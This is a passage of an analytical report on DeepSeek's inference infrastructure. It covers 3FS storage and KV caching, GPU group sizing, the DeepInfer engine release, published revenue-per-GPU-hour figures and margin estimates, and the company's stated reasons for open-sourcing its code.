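General-purpose file systems usually keep recently read data in memory in case it is needed again. According to Tom's Hardware, 3FS has no such read cache. This makes sense for training, where programs read samples in random order from a dataset far larger than memory. In a blog analysis of the design, Chugh describes the typical load as thousands of clients reading at random from petabytes of unchanging data, with occasional bursts of writing when a training run saves its progress.

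#### The published benchmarks

DeepSeek published results for three kinds of work. A tebibyte (TiB) is about 1,100 gigabytes, and a gibibyte (GiB) is about 1.07.

| Test | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading large blocks | 180 storage machines, more than 500 clients | 6.6 TiB/s in total |
| Sorting | 25 storage machines, 50 computing machines | 110.5 TiB in 30 minutes and 14 seconds |
| KV cache lookup | Client machines with one 400-gigabit network card each | Up to 40 GiB/s per client |

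Chugh compares the first result with the network's limit. Each storage machine has two network cards that move 25 gigabytes a second each, so

180 × 2 × 25 GB/s = 9,000 GB/s

and 6.6 TiB/s, or about 7,260 gigabytes a second, is 81% of that. Training jobs were reading from the same machines at the time. Tom's Hardware puts this extra traffic at 1.4 terabytes a second, which means the network was nearly full. A client that reads cache at 40 GiB/s likewise uses about 86% of its network card. In both tests the software left little of the hardware's speed unused.

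Tom's Hardware also compares 3FS with Ceph, a widely used open-source storage system whose developers had reported 1.1 terabytes a second. Their cluster was smaller, so the sixfold difference reflects the amount of hardware more than differences in design.

The sorting test used smallpond, a data-processing tool that DeepSeek released on the same day. Smallpond runs on top of 3FS and helps prepare training data, so a company that only serves a model doesn't need it. In the test, smallpond first divided the records into 8,192 groups by the opening bits of their keys, then sorted each group separately. The groups averaged about 14 GiB each, which fits easily in one machine's memory. Both steps read from and wrote to 3FS, so this test, unlike the other two, also covers writing.

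### What a cache system adds to a file system

3FS retrieves files by name, but it does not track which file holds the cache for which text. The cache manager, which DeepSeek has not published, finds the right file for a given text.

Public engines show how such a lookup can work. vLLM, for example, divides text into blocks of equal length and gives each block a key that depends on its own tokens and on the key of the block before it:

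key_n = hash(key_(n−1), tokens in block n)

Two texts have the same key for block n only if they are identical from the beginning through the end of that block. The manager calculates the keys for a new request and looks them up in order until one is missing. Every block before the missing one can be loaded from storage. With blocks of 256 tokens, a request of 98,440 tokens would have 384 full blocks, each taking up about 228 kilobytes in V4.1-Flash's format.

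The manager also has to delete old entries, deliver the data before the GPU needs it, and keep entries from different model versions separate, since new weights produce different keys and values for the same text.

#### Two stores with different lifetimes

DeepSeek keeps V4.1-Flash's global cache in 3FS and its sliding-window cache in the memory of the host machines. 华尔街见闻 gives DeepSeek's production figures:

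| | Global cache | Sliding-window cache |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | SSDs, managed by 3FS | Ordinary memory |
| How long it stays | 3 days for agents, 7 days for chatbots | About 180 seconds |
| Size of the store | About 100 PiB | 10% of each machine's memory |
| If an entry is missing | Process the text again | Replay the last 128 tokens |

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the 10% figure and a guaranteed minimum lifetime of 72 hours for global entries. A pebibyte (PiB) is 1,024 TiB, or about 1.13 million gigabytes. According to Lockwood, the 2,880 drives of the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster provided a little over 20 PiB after mirroring, so the store for V4.1-Flash's cache alone is about five times as large.

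The small memory store is large enough because it keeps each window only briefly. Suppose a machine with 2 terabytes of memory handles 200 requests a second and saves one 1.3-megabyte window for each. In 180 seconds it saves 36,000 windows, which take up 47 gigabytes of the 200 gigabytes set aside. Keeping the windows for three days would take 68 terabytes. The global cache would not fit in memory even for 180 seconds, because 36,000 conversations of 98,440 tokens each need 3.2 terabytes.

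More than 98% of lookups for a window succeed, which means that nearly all follow-up requests arrive within about three minutes. It may then seem wasteful to store the global cache for days. But the few late requests are very expensive without it. If 2% of requests came late and had to start from nothing, the average number of tokens to process per request would be

0.98 × 2,760 + 0.02 × 98,440 ≈ 4,670

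or about 70% more than with long-term storage. This assumes that late conversations are as long as the others. With the stored cache, a late request costs only the replay of 128 tokens, which adds less than 5% to the work for 2,760 new ones.

Agents write much more text per session than people chatting do, which may be why DeepSeek deletes their cache sooner.

#### A conversation of a million tokens

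If a programmer leaves a million-token conversation with a coding agent in the evening and returns the next morning, the window will have long expired, but the global cache will still be in 3FS. At 890 bytes per token, that cache takes up 890 megabytes.

The table compares this with the same conversation in V3's format, which uses about 70 kilobytes per token, though V3 did not accept texts this long. The reading time assumes the read speed of 40 GiB/s that DeepSeek measured for one client in 2025.

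| | V3's format | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cache for a million tokens | 70 GB | 0.89 GB |
| Time to read it from 3FS | 1.6 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Conversations of this length that fit in 100 PiB | 1.6 million | 127 million |

Recomputing the cache would take eight of the faster cards in DeepSeek's Ascend comparison about 1.6 seconds at full load, roughly 80 times as long as V4.1-Flash needs to load it. With V3's format, loading would also have taken about 1.6 seconds.

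DeepSeek (2026) advertises that V4.1-Flash needs an eighth as much SSD storage as its predecessor. Moving the sliding windows to memory nearly halved the data stored on SSD, and the remaining global cache shrank to a quarter of its former size. Keeping the same conversations in V4-Flash's format would take about 800 PiB.

Customers pay less for cached input. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak prices of $0.003 per million input tokens found in the cache and $0.15 per million that are not. At those prices, the programmer's million tokens cost 0.3 cents instead of 15. Input for the average request of 98,440 tokens costs about 0.07 cents with the cache and 1.5 cents without it.

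#### Do the storage figures fit the traffic?

DeepSeek says that its 3FS storage reaches a peak of 10 TiB/s for reading and about 850 GiB/s for writing. Both are far more than one cluster should need. The cluster handles about 1.8 billion tokens a second on average. Even if every one of them came from the cache, reading 890 bytes for each would take only

1.8 billion × 890 bytes ≈ 1.5 TiB/s

The gap is wider for writing. If 2.8% of the tokens were new, as in the Ascend figures, saving them would take about 42 GiB/s, a twentieth of the reported peak. A week of those tokens would fill 24 PiB, or 48 PiB with a second copy.

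Traffic has peaks, and the share of new text may be higher in the service as a whole than in the two hours of the Ascend sample. Neither seems enough to explain a factor of twenty. The speeds may be what the storage can deliver rather than what customers used, or the storage may also serve other clusters and research, as 3FS did in 2025. Either way, another operator with similar traffic could probably manage with much less than 100 PiB of storage.

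### How many GPUs the design needs

雷峰网 describes DeepSeek prefill groups of two to eight chips, which fit inside an ordinary eight-GPU machine. Decode needs linked groups of 64 to 128 chips. In February 2025, prefill groups had 32 GPUs and decode groups had 144.

The arithmetic of experts explains why the two phases differ so much. V4.1-Flash sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, so an average expert receives one token in 64. To give every expert the 300 or so tokens that keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, a group needs

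300 × 64 = 19,200 tokens at a time

In prefill, that is 2,400 tokens for each of eight GPUs, fewer than one average request supplies. Small groups are therefore enough, and the exchange between experts can stay inside one machine.

In decode, each conversation contributes only its newest token and the draft tokens that the main model checks. At five tokens per conversation, 19,200 tokens come from 3,840 conversations, or 60 per GPU in a group of 64. A group of 128 needs only 30 conversations per GPU, and each GPU holds and reads half as many experts, so customers get their answers faster.

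Cache memory hardly limits these numbers now. Sixty conversations of 98,440 tokens each take up 5.3 gigabytes in total in V4.1-Flash's global format, compared with 415 gigabytes in V3's format, which is more than five H100s can hold.

The smallest deployment DeepSeek describes as efficient has 64 GPUs for prefill (the equivalent of eight ordinary machines) and 64 for decode. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Erdil assumed for older chips, these 128 GPUs would cost more than $6,000 a day, even without enough customers to keep them busy. DeepSeek reduces this risk by automatically changing the proportion of prefill and decode machines as traffic changes. An operator using DeepInfer would have to build this automatic adjustment too.

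### Running the model today

A team that wants to offer V4.1-Flash to customers has at least three engines to choose from:

| | DeepInfer | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | V4.1-Flash | Many | Many |
| Chips for V4.1-Flash | Nvidia's Blackwell data-center GPUs, Ascend 950 | Nvidia H100 to GB300, AMD MI300X to MI355X | Several, including Nvidia H200 and GB300 |
| How programs use it | Python, for offline jobs | API server | API server |
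| Separate prefill and decode | Operator has to connect them | Supported | Supported |
| Cache outside the GPU | Not published | Available through projects such as LMCache | HiCache or a Mooncake store |

The table supports the forum overview's advice to use vLLM or SGLang. Even a team with Blackwell chips would first have to write a server and a cache system for DeepInfer, both of which the other two engines already provide.

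V4.1-Flash also needs particular versions of the public engines. It requires vLLM 0.31.0 or later. SGLang's guide, *DeepSeek-V4.1*, directs users to a preview version packaged for Docker because the standard release can't serve the model yet, but the model's Hugging Face page gives a command that installs the standard release.

Even a working installation may not behave like DeepSeek's service. V4.1-Flash has a setting from 0 to 100 for how much it reasons before answering, and programs usually choose a named level. vLLM's recipe for the model warns that the same names stand for different numbers:

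| Level | DeepSeek's API | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| low | 50 | 25 |
| high | 75 | 50 |
| xhigh | – | 75 |
| max | 100 | 100 |

A customer who moves from DeepSeek's API to a vLLM server and keeps the setting "high" gets less reasoning, and might blame the server for worse answers. Passing 75 instead of "high" avoids this. vLLM also turns reasoning on by default, so if the program allows only a short answer, the model can use the whole limit on reasoning and return an empty reply, which looks like a broken model, according to the recipe.

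DeepInfer is more useful to other groups. Researchers can run it for experiments and large offline jobs, especially where they need the same output every time. Engine developers can study how DeepSeek schedules batches, and the license permits them to copy what works. Companies with Ascend 950 chips have another reason to consider it, because vLLM's recipe lists only Nvidia and AMD chips as having passed its tests with the model.

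### Since the release

The gaps were still open after the Ascend update of 1 December.

The public engines and the hardware around them have kept improving. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports a November test on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack in which a single agent received 848 tokens a second, up 42% from 596 on the same rack about a month earlier. At the new rate, a 1,000-token answer takes 1.2 seconds. The test measures only one session and doesn't show how many customers the rack could serve at once, so it can't confirm or refute DeepSeek's throughput claims.

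DeepSeek remains the only source for those claims. The forum overview points out that outsiders cannot check the figure of 155 trillion tokens a day. Anyone with 128 suitable GPUs could partly check it by measuring the published engine's speed on new text. But the service finds most of its input in the cache, and how well the cache works depends on the unpublished code and on customers' habits.

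## What the published revenue figures show

DeepSeek has twice published revenue figures alongside its infrastructure releases, in March 2025 for V3 and R1 and in October 2026 for V4.1-Flash. Neither figure shows how much money DeepSeek received. DeepSeek acknowledged that the 2025 figure was theoretical, because it multiplied its token counts by a list price that many users didn't pay. 腾讯科技 describes the 2026 figure as theoretical too.

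### March 2025: a 545% margin on paper

The 2025 calculation covers 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that serving took an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 a day

DeepSeek calculated revenue as if every token came from R1, the more expensive of the two models. The prices below are from Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

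| | Tokens | R1 price per million | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input found in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 | 9% |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 | 26% |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 | 65% |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 | |

DeepSeek's total is $562,027. The small difference comes from rounding in the token counts. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, which is 545% of the cost, or 84.5% of revenue, the way companies usually state gross margin. The service used 43,536 GPU-hours that day, so the theoretical revenue was $12.91 per GPU-hour.

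DeepSeek said its real income was much lower because V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. It didn't say how much lower, but 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered its $87,072 cost. If customers had paid for half the tokens, at half of R1's prices on average, revenue would have been about $140,500, or 61% above cost.

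The cost figure is also favorable to DeepSeek, because it counts machines only while they were serving customers. Renting 278 machines, the daily peak, for all 24 hours would have cost $106,752 and lowered the theoretical margin to 426%.

### October 2026: $38 per GPU-hour

DeepSeek published two new figures with DeepInfer. A single cluster processes 155 trillion tokens a day, and Riley reports that revenue "at off-peak pricing" works out to $38 per GPU-hour.

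Some Chinese reports misread the second figure. The original wording, which 凤凰网科技 reproduces, is 按谷价, literally "at the valley price". Chinese utilities use the same word for off-peak electricity, and 华尔街见闻 changed the phrase to 谷电价, the off-peak electricity price. 龙 made the same mistake in slightly different words in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. But electricity prices affect what a service costs to run, not what its customers pay. DeepSeek was referring to its API price list, which has lower rates outside business hours.

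The off-peak rates per million tokens are $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. Yotta Labs (2026) reports that these rates stayed the same when DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October, three days before it published the $38 figure.

Peak rates are twice the off-peak rates. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026), they apply on weekdays from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, or 35 of the week's 168 hours. DeepSeek therefore chose the lower, more cautious of its two price lists. If traffic were spread evenly over the week, charging each rate during its own hours would give about $46 per GPU-hour, and more if customers were busiest during business hours.

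### How many GPUs the two figures imply

DeepSeek disclosed neither the number of its clusters nor the number of GPUs in them, and 凤凰网科技 concludes that outsiders can't work out its real revenue. For the one cluster, though, the two published figures and the price list come close to giving the number of GPUs:

G = T × P / (24 × R)

G is the number of GPUs, T the millions of tokens per day (155 million), P the average price per million tokens and R the revenue per GPU-hour ($38). With these values, G is about 170,000 × P. The average price depends on the mix of tokens:

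P = 0.003 × cached share + 0.15 × new share + 0.60 × output share

DeepSeek didn't publish the mix for this cluster. The first row below uses an outside assumption, discussed in the next part. The second uses the 97.2% cache rate that DeepSeek later reported for input on its Ascend machines.

| Cached input | New input | Output | Average price per million | Revenue per day | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
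| 97% | 2% | 1% | $0.0119 | $1.85 million | 2,020 |
| 96.2% | 2.8% | 1% | $0.0131 | $2.03 million | 2,220 |
| 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% | $0.0097 | $1.50 million | 1,640 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | $0.0267 | $4.14 million | 4,540 |

A cluster of about 2,000 GPUs seems most likely. When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September, it invited companies planning a deployment "with 2,000 GPUs + a storage cluster" to get in touch. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests DeepSeek thinks of its system in units of this size.

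At $1.85 million a day, the cluster's tokens would be worth about $670 million a year. A September report linked from 龙's article put DeepSeek's annualized revenue above $1 billion. The two annual figures are of similar size, but the reported revenue would include any other clusters and models, so it doesn't confirm the $38 figure.

### An outside estimate of the margin

Within a day, a technology investment researcher who posts on X as Zephyr estimated DeepSeek's gross margin on inference at 84.2% to 96.1%. According to 龙, Zephyr assumed that 97% of tokens are cached input, 2% new input and 1% output. He used DeepSeek's benchmark speeds of 80,000 tokens a second per GPU in prefill and 16,000 in decode, and treated cached input as needing no GPU time.

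With this mix, a GPU-hour divides into about 17 minutes of prefill and 43 minutes of decode:

| | Tokens per GPU-hour | Off-peak price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 3,991 million | $0.003 | $11.97 |
| New input | 82 million | $0.15 | $12.34 |
| Output | 41 million | $0.60 | $24.69 |
| Total | 4,114 million | | $49.00 |

Nearly a quarter of the revenue comes from cached input, which the GPUs don't have to process again. It is sold at a fiftieth of the price of new input, but there is so much of it that it brings in almost as much money as new input does.

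Zephyr then replaced the ideal $49 with DeepSeek's $38, which fits DeepSeek's statement that production reaches about 80% of benchmark performance. For costs he used $1.50 to $6 per GPU-hour:

(38 − 6) / 38 = 84.2%

(38 − 1.50) / 38 = 96.1%

The corrected margin range no longer depends on the token mix, only on DeepSeek's $38 figure and the cost of a GPU. Doubts about the 97% figure therefore affect the estimated cluster size but not the margin.

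The upper end is hard to believe for a company that rents its chips. Morph's *DeepInfra Pricing* (2026) lists July prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips of $4.89 an hour for a B300 and $29.52 an hour for eight B200s, or $3.69 each. These prices give margins of 87% and 90%, respectively. A company that owns its chips may have lower costs, but DeepSeek hasn't published its costs.

At Zephyr's highest cost, $6, revenue exceeds cost by 533%, almost the same as DeepSeek's 545% in 2025. The two headline figures look very different mainly because DeepSeek divided profit by cost, while Zephyr divided it by revenue.

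#### What the estimate omits

Zephyr compared only the price of tokens with the price of a GPU. Some of the omitted costs are small. For example, DeepSeek's cache store of about 100 PiB is about 56 terabytes for each of 2,020 GPUs. Even at an assumed $500 per terabyte, spread over five years, the drives would add only about 64 cents per GPU-hour.

Unpaid use and idle machines could matter more. 腾讯科技 notes that DeepSeek didn't disclose what share of the traffic is paid or how it recognizes revenue. If the $38 includes free chatbot use priced as if it were paid, as the 2025 figure did, actual income is lower. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek counted GPUs that were switched on but idle.

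An invented example gives a sense of scale. Let customers pay for 60% of the tokens, let one GPU stand idle for every four in use, and let each GPU cost $3.69 an hour plus the 64 cents for storage:

revenue: 0.60 × $38 = $22.80

cost: 1.25 × $3.69 + $0.64 = $5.25

The margin is still 77%. Serving the model can therefore be very profitable even if the headline figure is far too generous.

DeepSeek also has to pay for training and staff, however efficiently it serves each token. 腾讯科技 cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that in 2025 OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and development and $8.0 billion on inference, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion, respectively. If DeepSeek also spent as much on research computing as on serving, the 77% in the example would fall to 54%, before staff costs.

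Zephyr also claimed margins of 95% for the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic, but reported company figures are much lower. 腾讯科技 cites The Information, which put OpenAI's 2025 gross margin at about 33% and Anthropic's expected margin at about 40%, and blamed higher-than-planned inference costs. These figures are older and cover whole businesses, including subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee regardless of use. They still suggest that a calculation based on fully used GPUs and list prices is a poor guide to what a company earns.

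### Breaking even at $10 per GPU-hour

腾讯科技 works through a more demanding case, in which a GPU costs $10 an hour with everything included. That is an assumption, not DeepSeek's actual cost. If C is the cost per GPU-hour and R the revenue from a fully used GPU, the share of full output that an operator has to sell is

C / R = 10 / 38 = 26.3%

At 50%, the operator takes in $19 and keeps $9.

The share of capacity needed to break even rises quickly as revenue falls. If customers paid for only 60% of the tokens, as in the example above, the operator would have to run at 44% of capacity. DeepSeek's own revenue figure for Huawei's chips is lower still. Caixin reported in December that each Ascend card brings in 118 yuan an hour, or about $18 at the exchange rate implied by DeepSeek's yuan and dollar price lists. At a cost of $10 an hour, break-even would be about 56% of capacity, though an Ascend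 card may well cost less to run.

The formula also assumes that revenue falls in proportion to use, but 腾讯科技 warns that it may not. An operator with few customers can't run just a quarter of an expert-parallel group.

DeepSeek's smallest efficient deployment has 128 GPUs, which cost $30,720 a day at $10 per GPU-hour. To cover this at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the operator would have to sell about 2.6 trillion tokens a day, assuming the token mix from Zephyr's estimate. That is 26 million requests of the average length on DeepSeek's Ascend machines, or about 300 per second.

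Rental prices can be misleading, including the B200 price of $3.69 that may make a full cost of $10 seem high. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, had revenue of $2.575 billion in the second quarter of 2026 but lost $626 million, with $1.393 billion in depreciation and amortization and $640 million in interest. Anyone who buys the chips with borrowed money also has depreciation and interest costs.

### Why downloading DeepInfer won't bring in $38

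The missing cache system makes the largest difference. Without stored cache, a GPU running at the benchmark speeds handles about 277 million tokens an hour with the same mix of work, down from 4.1 billion. If the operator charged each customer what DeepSeek would charge for the same request, the income would be

277 million × $0.0119 per million = $3.30 per GPU-hour

which is less than the rent for a B200. The operator could bill all input at the rate for new text instead and would then take in about $43 per GPU-hour, more than DeepSeek reports. But customers with long, repetitive conversations would pay 13 times as much as at DeepSeek, and few of them would stay.

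Public engines offer cache storage through other projects, so an operator can avoid the worst of this, but it still faces competition on price. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers of the model in early October. One of them, InferenceNet, charged $0.045 per million tokens of new input, less than a third of DeepSeek's off-peak rate. A GPU running only prefill at DeepSeek's benchmark speed processes $43 worth of new input an hour at DeepSeek's price and $13 worth at InferenceNet's.

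For cached input, however, InferenceNet charged $0.015, five times DeepSeek's rate, so the 97/2/1 mix would cost a customer 55% more there than at DeepSeek off-peak. Other providers can undercut DeepSeek on new documents, but coding agents mostly resend old text, and DeepSeek's cache lets it charge prices for that work that are hard to match.

Prices can also change within days. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) tracks OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. It shows the V4.1-Flash rate there falling on 24 November from $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output to $0.03 and $0.20, then returning to the old level two days later. At the lower rate, an hour of decode at DeepSeek's benchmark speed is worth $11.52 instead of $34.56.

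An operator who matched DeepSeek's prices and cache would also need equally fast chips and enough customers to keep them busy. 腾讯科技 points out that DeepSeek didn't fully disclose the hardware behind the $38 figure, so nobody can tell how similar another cluster is to DeepSeek's.

### Comparing 2025 with 2026

Revenue per GPU-hour rose 2.9-fold, from $12.91 to $38. Almost everything else changed along with DeepSeek's software, so the increase doesn't measure how much the software improved.

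| | February 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | V3 and R1 | V4.1-Flash |
| Chips | H800 | Not fully disclosed |
| Prices used | R1's, without discounts | V4.1-Flash, off-peak |
| GPUs | 1,814 on average | About 2,000, inferred |
| Tokens per day | 776 billion | 155 trillion |
| Cached input, share of all tokens | 44% | 97%, assumed |
| Output, share of all tokens | 22% | 1%, assumed |

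Tokens per day grew 200-fold on a similar number of GPUs, but most of the growth is cached text. Each GPU processed about 10 million new input and output tokens an hour in 2025 and, with the assumed mix, about 96 million in 2026. This nearly tenfold increase came with faster chips and a model that uses 16 billion parameters per output token instead of 37 billion. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from these changes and how much from better software.

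Prices fell steeply over the same period, which hides part of the gain. At the 2026 off-peak rates, DeepSeek's February 2025 traffic would have been worth $3.26 per GPU-hour, so the increase to $38 is nearly twelvefold. At R1's rates for both years, the increase is about 42-fold, because R1's rate for cached input was 47 times the current one and the 2026 traffic is almost entirely cached input. Neither factor is the correct one, because the two services did such different work that the result depends on which year's prices one uses.

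Revenue per GPU-hour also changes whenever DeepSeek changes its prices. Fortune (2026) reported that on 16 August DeepSeek would raise the price of V4-Flash output from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 off-peak. The off-peak value of an hour of decode therefore more than doubled with no change in chips or code. In September DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash at lower rates. At the V4-Flash rates listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* two days before the launch, the cluster's October traffic would have been worth $57 per GPU-hour instead of $38.

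## What the releases have in common, and the reasons DeepSeek gives

DeepSeek published its serving system in stages between February 2025 and December 2026. The table compares these releases and also lists the April 2025 statement on the engine, which included no code.

| Release | Layer | Form and license | In production before release | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA, DeepEP, DeepGEMM (24–26 February 2025) | Kernels, communication | Code, MIT (Nvidia's terms for part of DeepEP) | Two months or more | The engine that calls them |
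| EPLB (27 February 2025) | Load balancing among experts | Code, MIT | Two months or more | The method of forecasting loads |
| 3FS (28 February 2025) | Storage beneath the cache | Code, MIT | Since 2024 or earlier | The cache manager |
| Overview of the V3 and R1 system (1 March 2025) | All | Description | Two months or more | The engine's code, and how the prefill and decode balancers work |
| Statement on the engine (April 2025) | Engine | Plans only | Built on a fork more than a year old | The engine |
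| DSpark and DeepSpec (27 June 2026) | Drafting | Code, trained drafters and a paper, MIT | Since May 2026 | The engine's scheduling code |
| Ascend toolkit (30 September 2026) | Kernels, communication | Code | Not disclosed | The engine |
| DeepInfer and deepseek-recipe (20 October 2026) | Engine, request conversion | Code, Apache 2.0 for DeepInfer | Six weeks with V4.1-Flash | API server, cache system, links between prefill and decode, balancing between copies of the model |
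| Ascend production code (1 December 2026) | Engine | Code | Not disclosed | The same parts |

DeepSeek rarely says when it began using a component. The two-month figures are measured from December 2024, when its V3 report described most of the methods, so some of the code may be older.

### From the chip upward

DeepSeek started with the code closest to the chips. It released its kernels and communication code in February 2025 and its engine in October 2026. It has published only part of each of the other three layers. For caching, it has released the file system that holds the cache but not the cache manager; for load balancing, the balancer for experts but not the ones for requests; and for the API, the converter for requests but not the server that receives them.

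Nearly all the published code works within a single copy of the model, while the closed code runs the service across many copies and machines. 3FS is an exception because it serves the whole cluster.

DeepSeek has usually described a component before publishing its code. The V3 report came two months before the first libraries, and the March 2025 overview came almost twenty months before DeepInfer. DeepSeek has now described the cache manager and the request balancers, so their code may follow. However, it first described the goals of two balancers in March 2025 and still hadn't published their code 21 months later.

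DeepSeek now publishes new work quickly. It published DSpark after using it to serve customers for less than two months, and it released DeepInfer 40 days after the model DeepInfer runs. The engine itself took much longer to come out. DeepSeek copied vLLM's code before April 2024, and outsiders could not see its modified version until at least two and a half years later.

The MIT and Apache licenses also let users keep their changes private. vLLM uses the Apache license, so DeepSeek was free to keep its modified copy private. DeepSeek chose to contribute its work back, and has given different reasons for that choice over the years.

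### Liang's interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang Wenfeng gave two interviews to the Chinese outlet Waves and otherwise stayed mostly out of public view until early 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

DeepSeek hadn't yet released a model when Liang gave the first interview, in May 2023. When 于 (2023) asked him about his business model in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Liang said the company could publish most of its training results and combine this with commercialization. He wanted even a small app to be able to use large models cheaply, and he didn't want a few companies to monopolize the technology. He said big companies might tie their models to their own platforms, while DeepSeek's would be open.

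In July 2024 the same reporter asked how a company that gives away its inventions can protect itself. Liang replied that closed source offers only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race* translates his description of open source as "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that doing so earned the company respect, helped attract people, and gave engineers the satisfaction of seeing others follow their work. He also ruled out moving to closed source, because he considered building a strong technical ecosystem more important.

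DeepSeek has kept publishing its models' weights, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that every model since R1 has had the MIT license. In both interviews, Liang talked about models and research and didn't mention serving software, so DeepSeek didn't break a promise by keeping the engine private in 2025.

The argument about talent is harder to check. DeepSeek gives its engineers public credit, for example by naming the developers of DualPipe and DSpark. Even so, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese article, some employees had left by March 2026 and others were questioning what their stock options were worth. Most employees stayed, and no group left together.

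Liang also said in 2024 that many Chinese chip projects struggled because they had no technical community around them and got their information second-hand. In 2026 DeepSeek acted consistently with that view by giving Huawei's other customers the same code it runs on Ascend chips.

### Shared momentum and a debt to others

In February 2025 DeepSeek gave a new reason for publishing: "every line shared becomes collective momentum that accelerates the journey". It presented the releases as the work of a tiny team sharing its progress "with full transparency", and hoped they would contribute to "our shared AGI goals". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

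The releases did create momentum, and DeepSeek got useful work back. Within months, Tencent's engineers had made DeepEP faster and Nvidia had added kernels to FlashMLA. DeepSeek's claim of "full transparency" was exaggerated, because the SGLang team had to write its own scheduler and test the expert balancer on substitute data.

By April, DeepSeek was mainly expressing gratitude, saying its progress would have been impossible without open-source software. Its training framework relied on PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks, and its inference engine was built on vLLM. DeepSeek also said that more and more people wanted to run V3 and R1, and that it wanted to give back as much as it could.

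In the same statement, DeepSeek also said it was too small to maintain a large open-source project. Liang's 2024 claim about publishing is reasonable for a paper, which needs little work after publication, but not for an engine, which has to be maintained.

DeepSeek partly returned the help it had received by releasing the libraries, which vLLM adopted, and by helping outside developers prepare for new models. LabIndex reports that DeepSeek gave these developers a small version of V4 around January 2026, about three months before the launch. That report is second-hand, but it is consistent with vLLM and SGLang both supporting V4 on release day. vLLM's developers had to wait eighteen months to see DeepSeek's changes to the engine, and DeepSeek then released them as a separate program for a single model, so vLLM's developers would have to adapt the changes before using them.

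### What Liang told investors in 2026

Liang's longest explanation comes from a leaked transcript of an investor meeting. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May 2026, and the transcript spread online in July. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, write that Bloomberg hadn't verified the transcript and that DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to questions.

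The transcript is probably genuine in outline. Fan and Li's sources said DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. But the text contains mistakes. Liang says DeepSeek wrote TileLang and used it to train V3, but a team at Peking University originally developed the language, and V4 is the model DeepSeek has said it trained with TileLang. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) also points out a line about "not open-sourcing" that contradicts the rest of the talk. Any single sentence is therefore weak evidence, but arguments that Liang repeats are more reliable.

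DeepSeek's position on fundraising had changed by then. In 2024 Liang had said he had no plans to raise money in the short term, but the 2026 round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. Sinocism (2026) carries a Chinese report that the round broke his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization".

He nevertheless told the investors that even DeepSeek's strongest model might be open, because he didn't think keeping one closed would necessarily bring a benefit. Fan and Li separately report that he promised in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models. Their report is better evidence than the transcript, but both concern models, not the software that serves them.

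#### Why open source wouldn't hurt revenue

Liang, who had called open source mainly cultural in 2024, now also defended it as good business. He argued that AI will be so valuable that no company can keep all the profit, and that any company that tries will lose to a rival content with less. According to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), he added that DeepSeek is still a company and has to think about survival.

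Liang supported this with DeepSeek's pricing rule, which sets API prices so that new equipment pays for itself in about ten months. Over a five-year life, the equipment would earn six times its price. He said other companies would find it very hard to match DeepSeek's costs even if DeepSeek told them everything, so they couldn't make money at its prices.

Suppose serving a batch of requests costs DeepSeek $1 and it charges $6. A rival whose costs are six times DeepSeek's only breaks even at that price. If DeepSeek charged $100, even a rival with twenty times its costs could undercut it. By this argument, open-sourcing its infrastructure is safe for DeepSeek as long as its margin stays smaller than its cost advantage.

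Market prices in October 2026 only partly supported Liang's claim. InferenceNet charged less than DeepSeek for new input, perhaps at a loss, but far more for cached input. The claim is therefore strongest for the work that depends most on the unpublished cache system.

The ten-month rule is also hard to reconcile with the $38 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek published in October. Assume that a GPU costs $60,000 with its share of the server and network. To earn that back in ten months, or about 7,300 hours, it has to bring in

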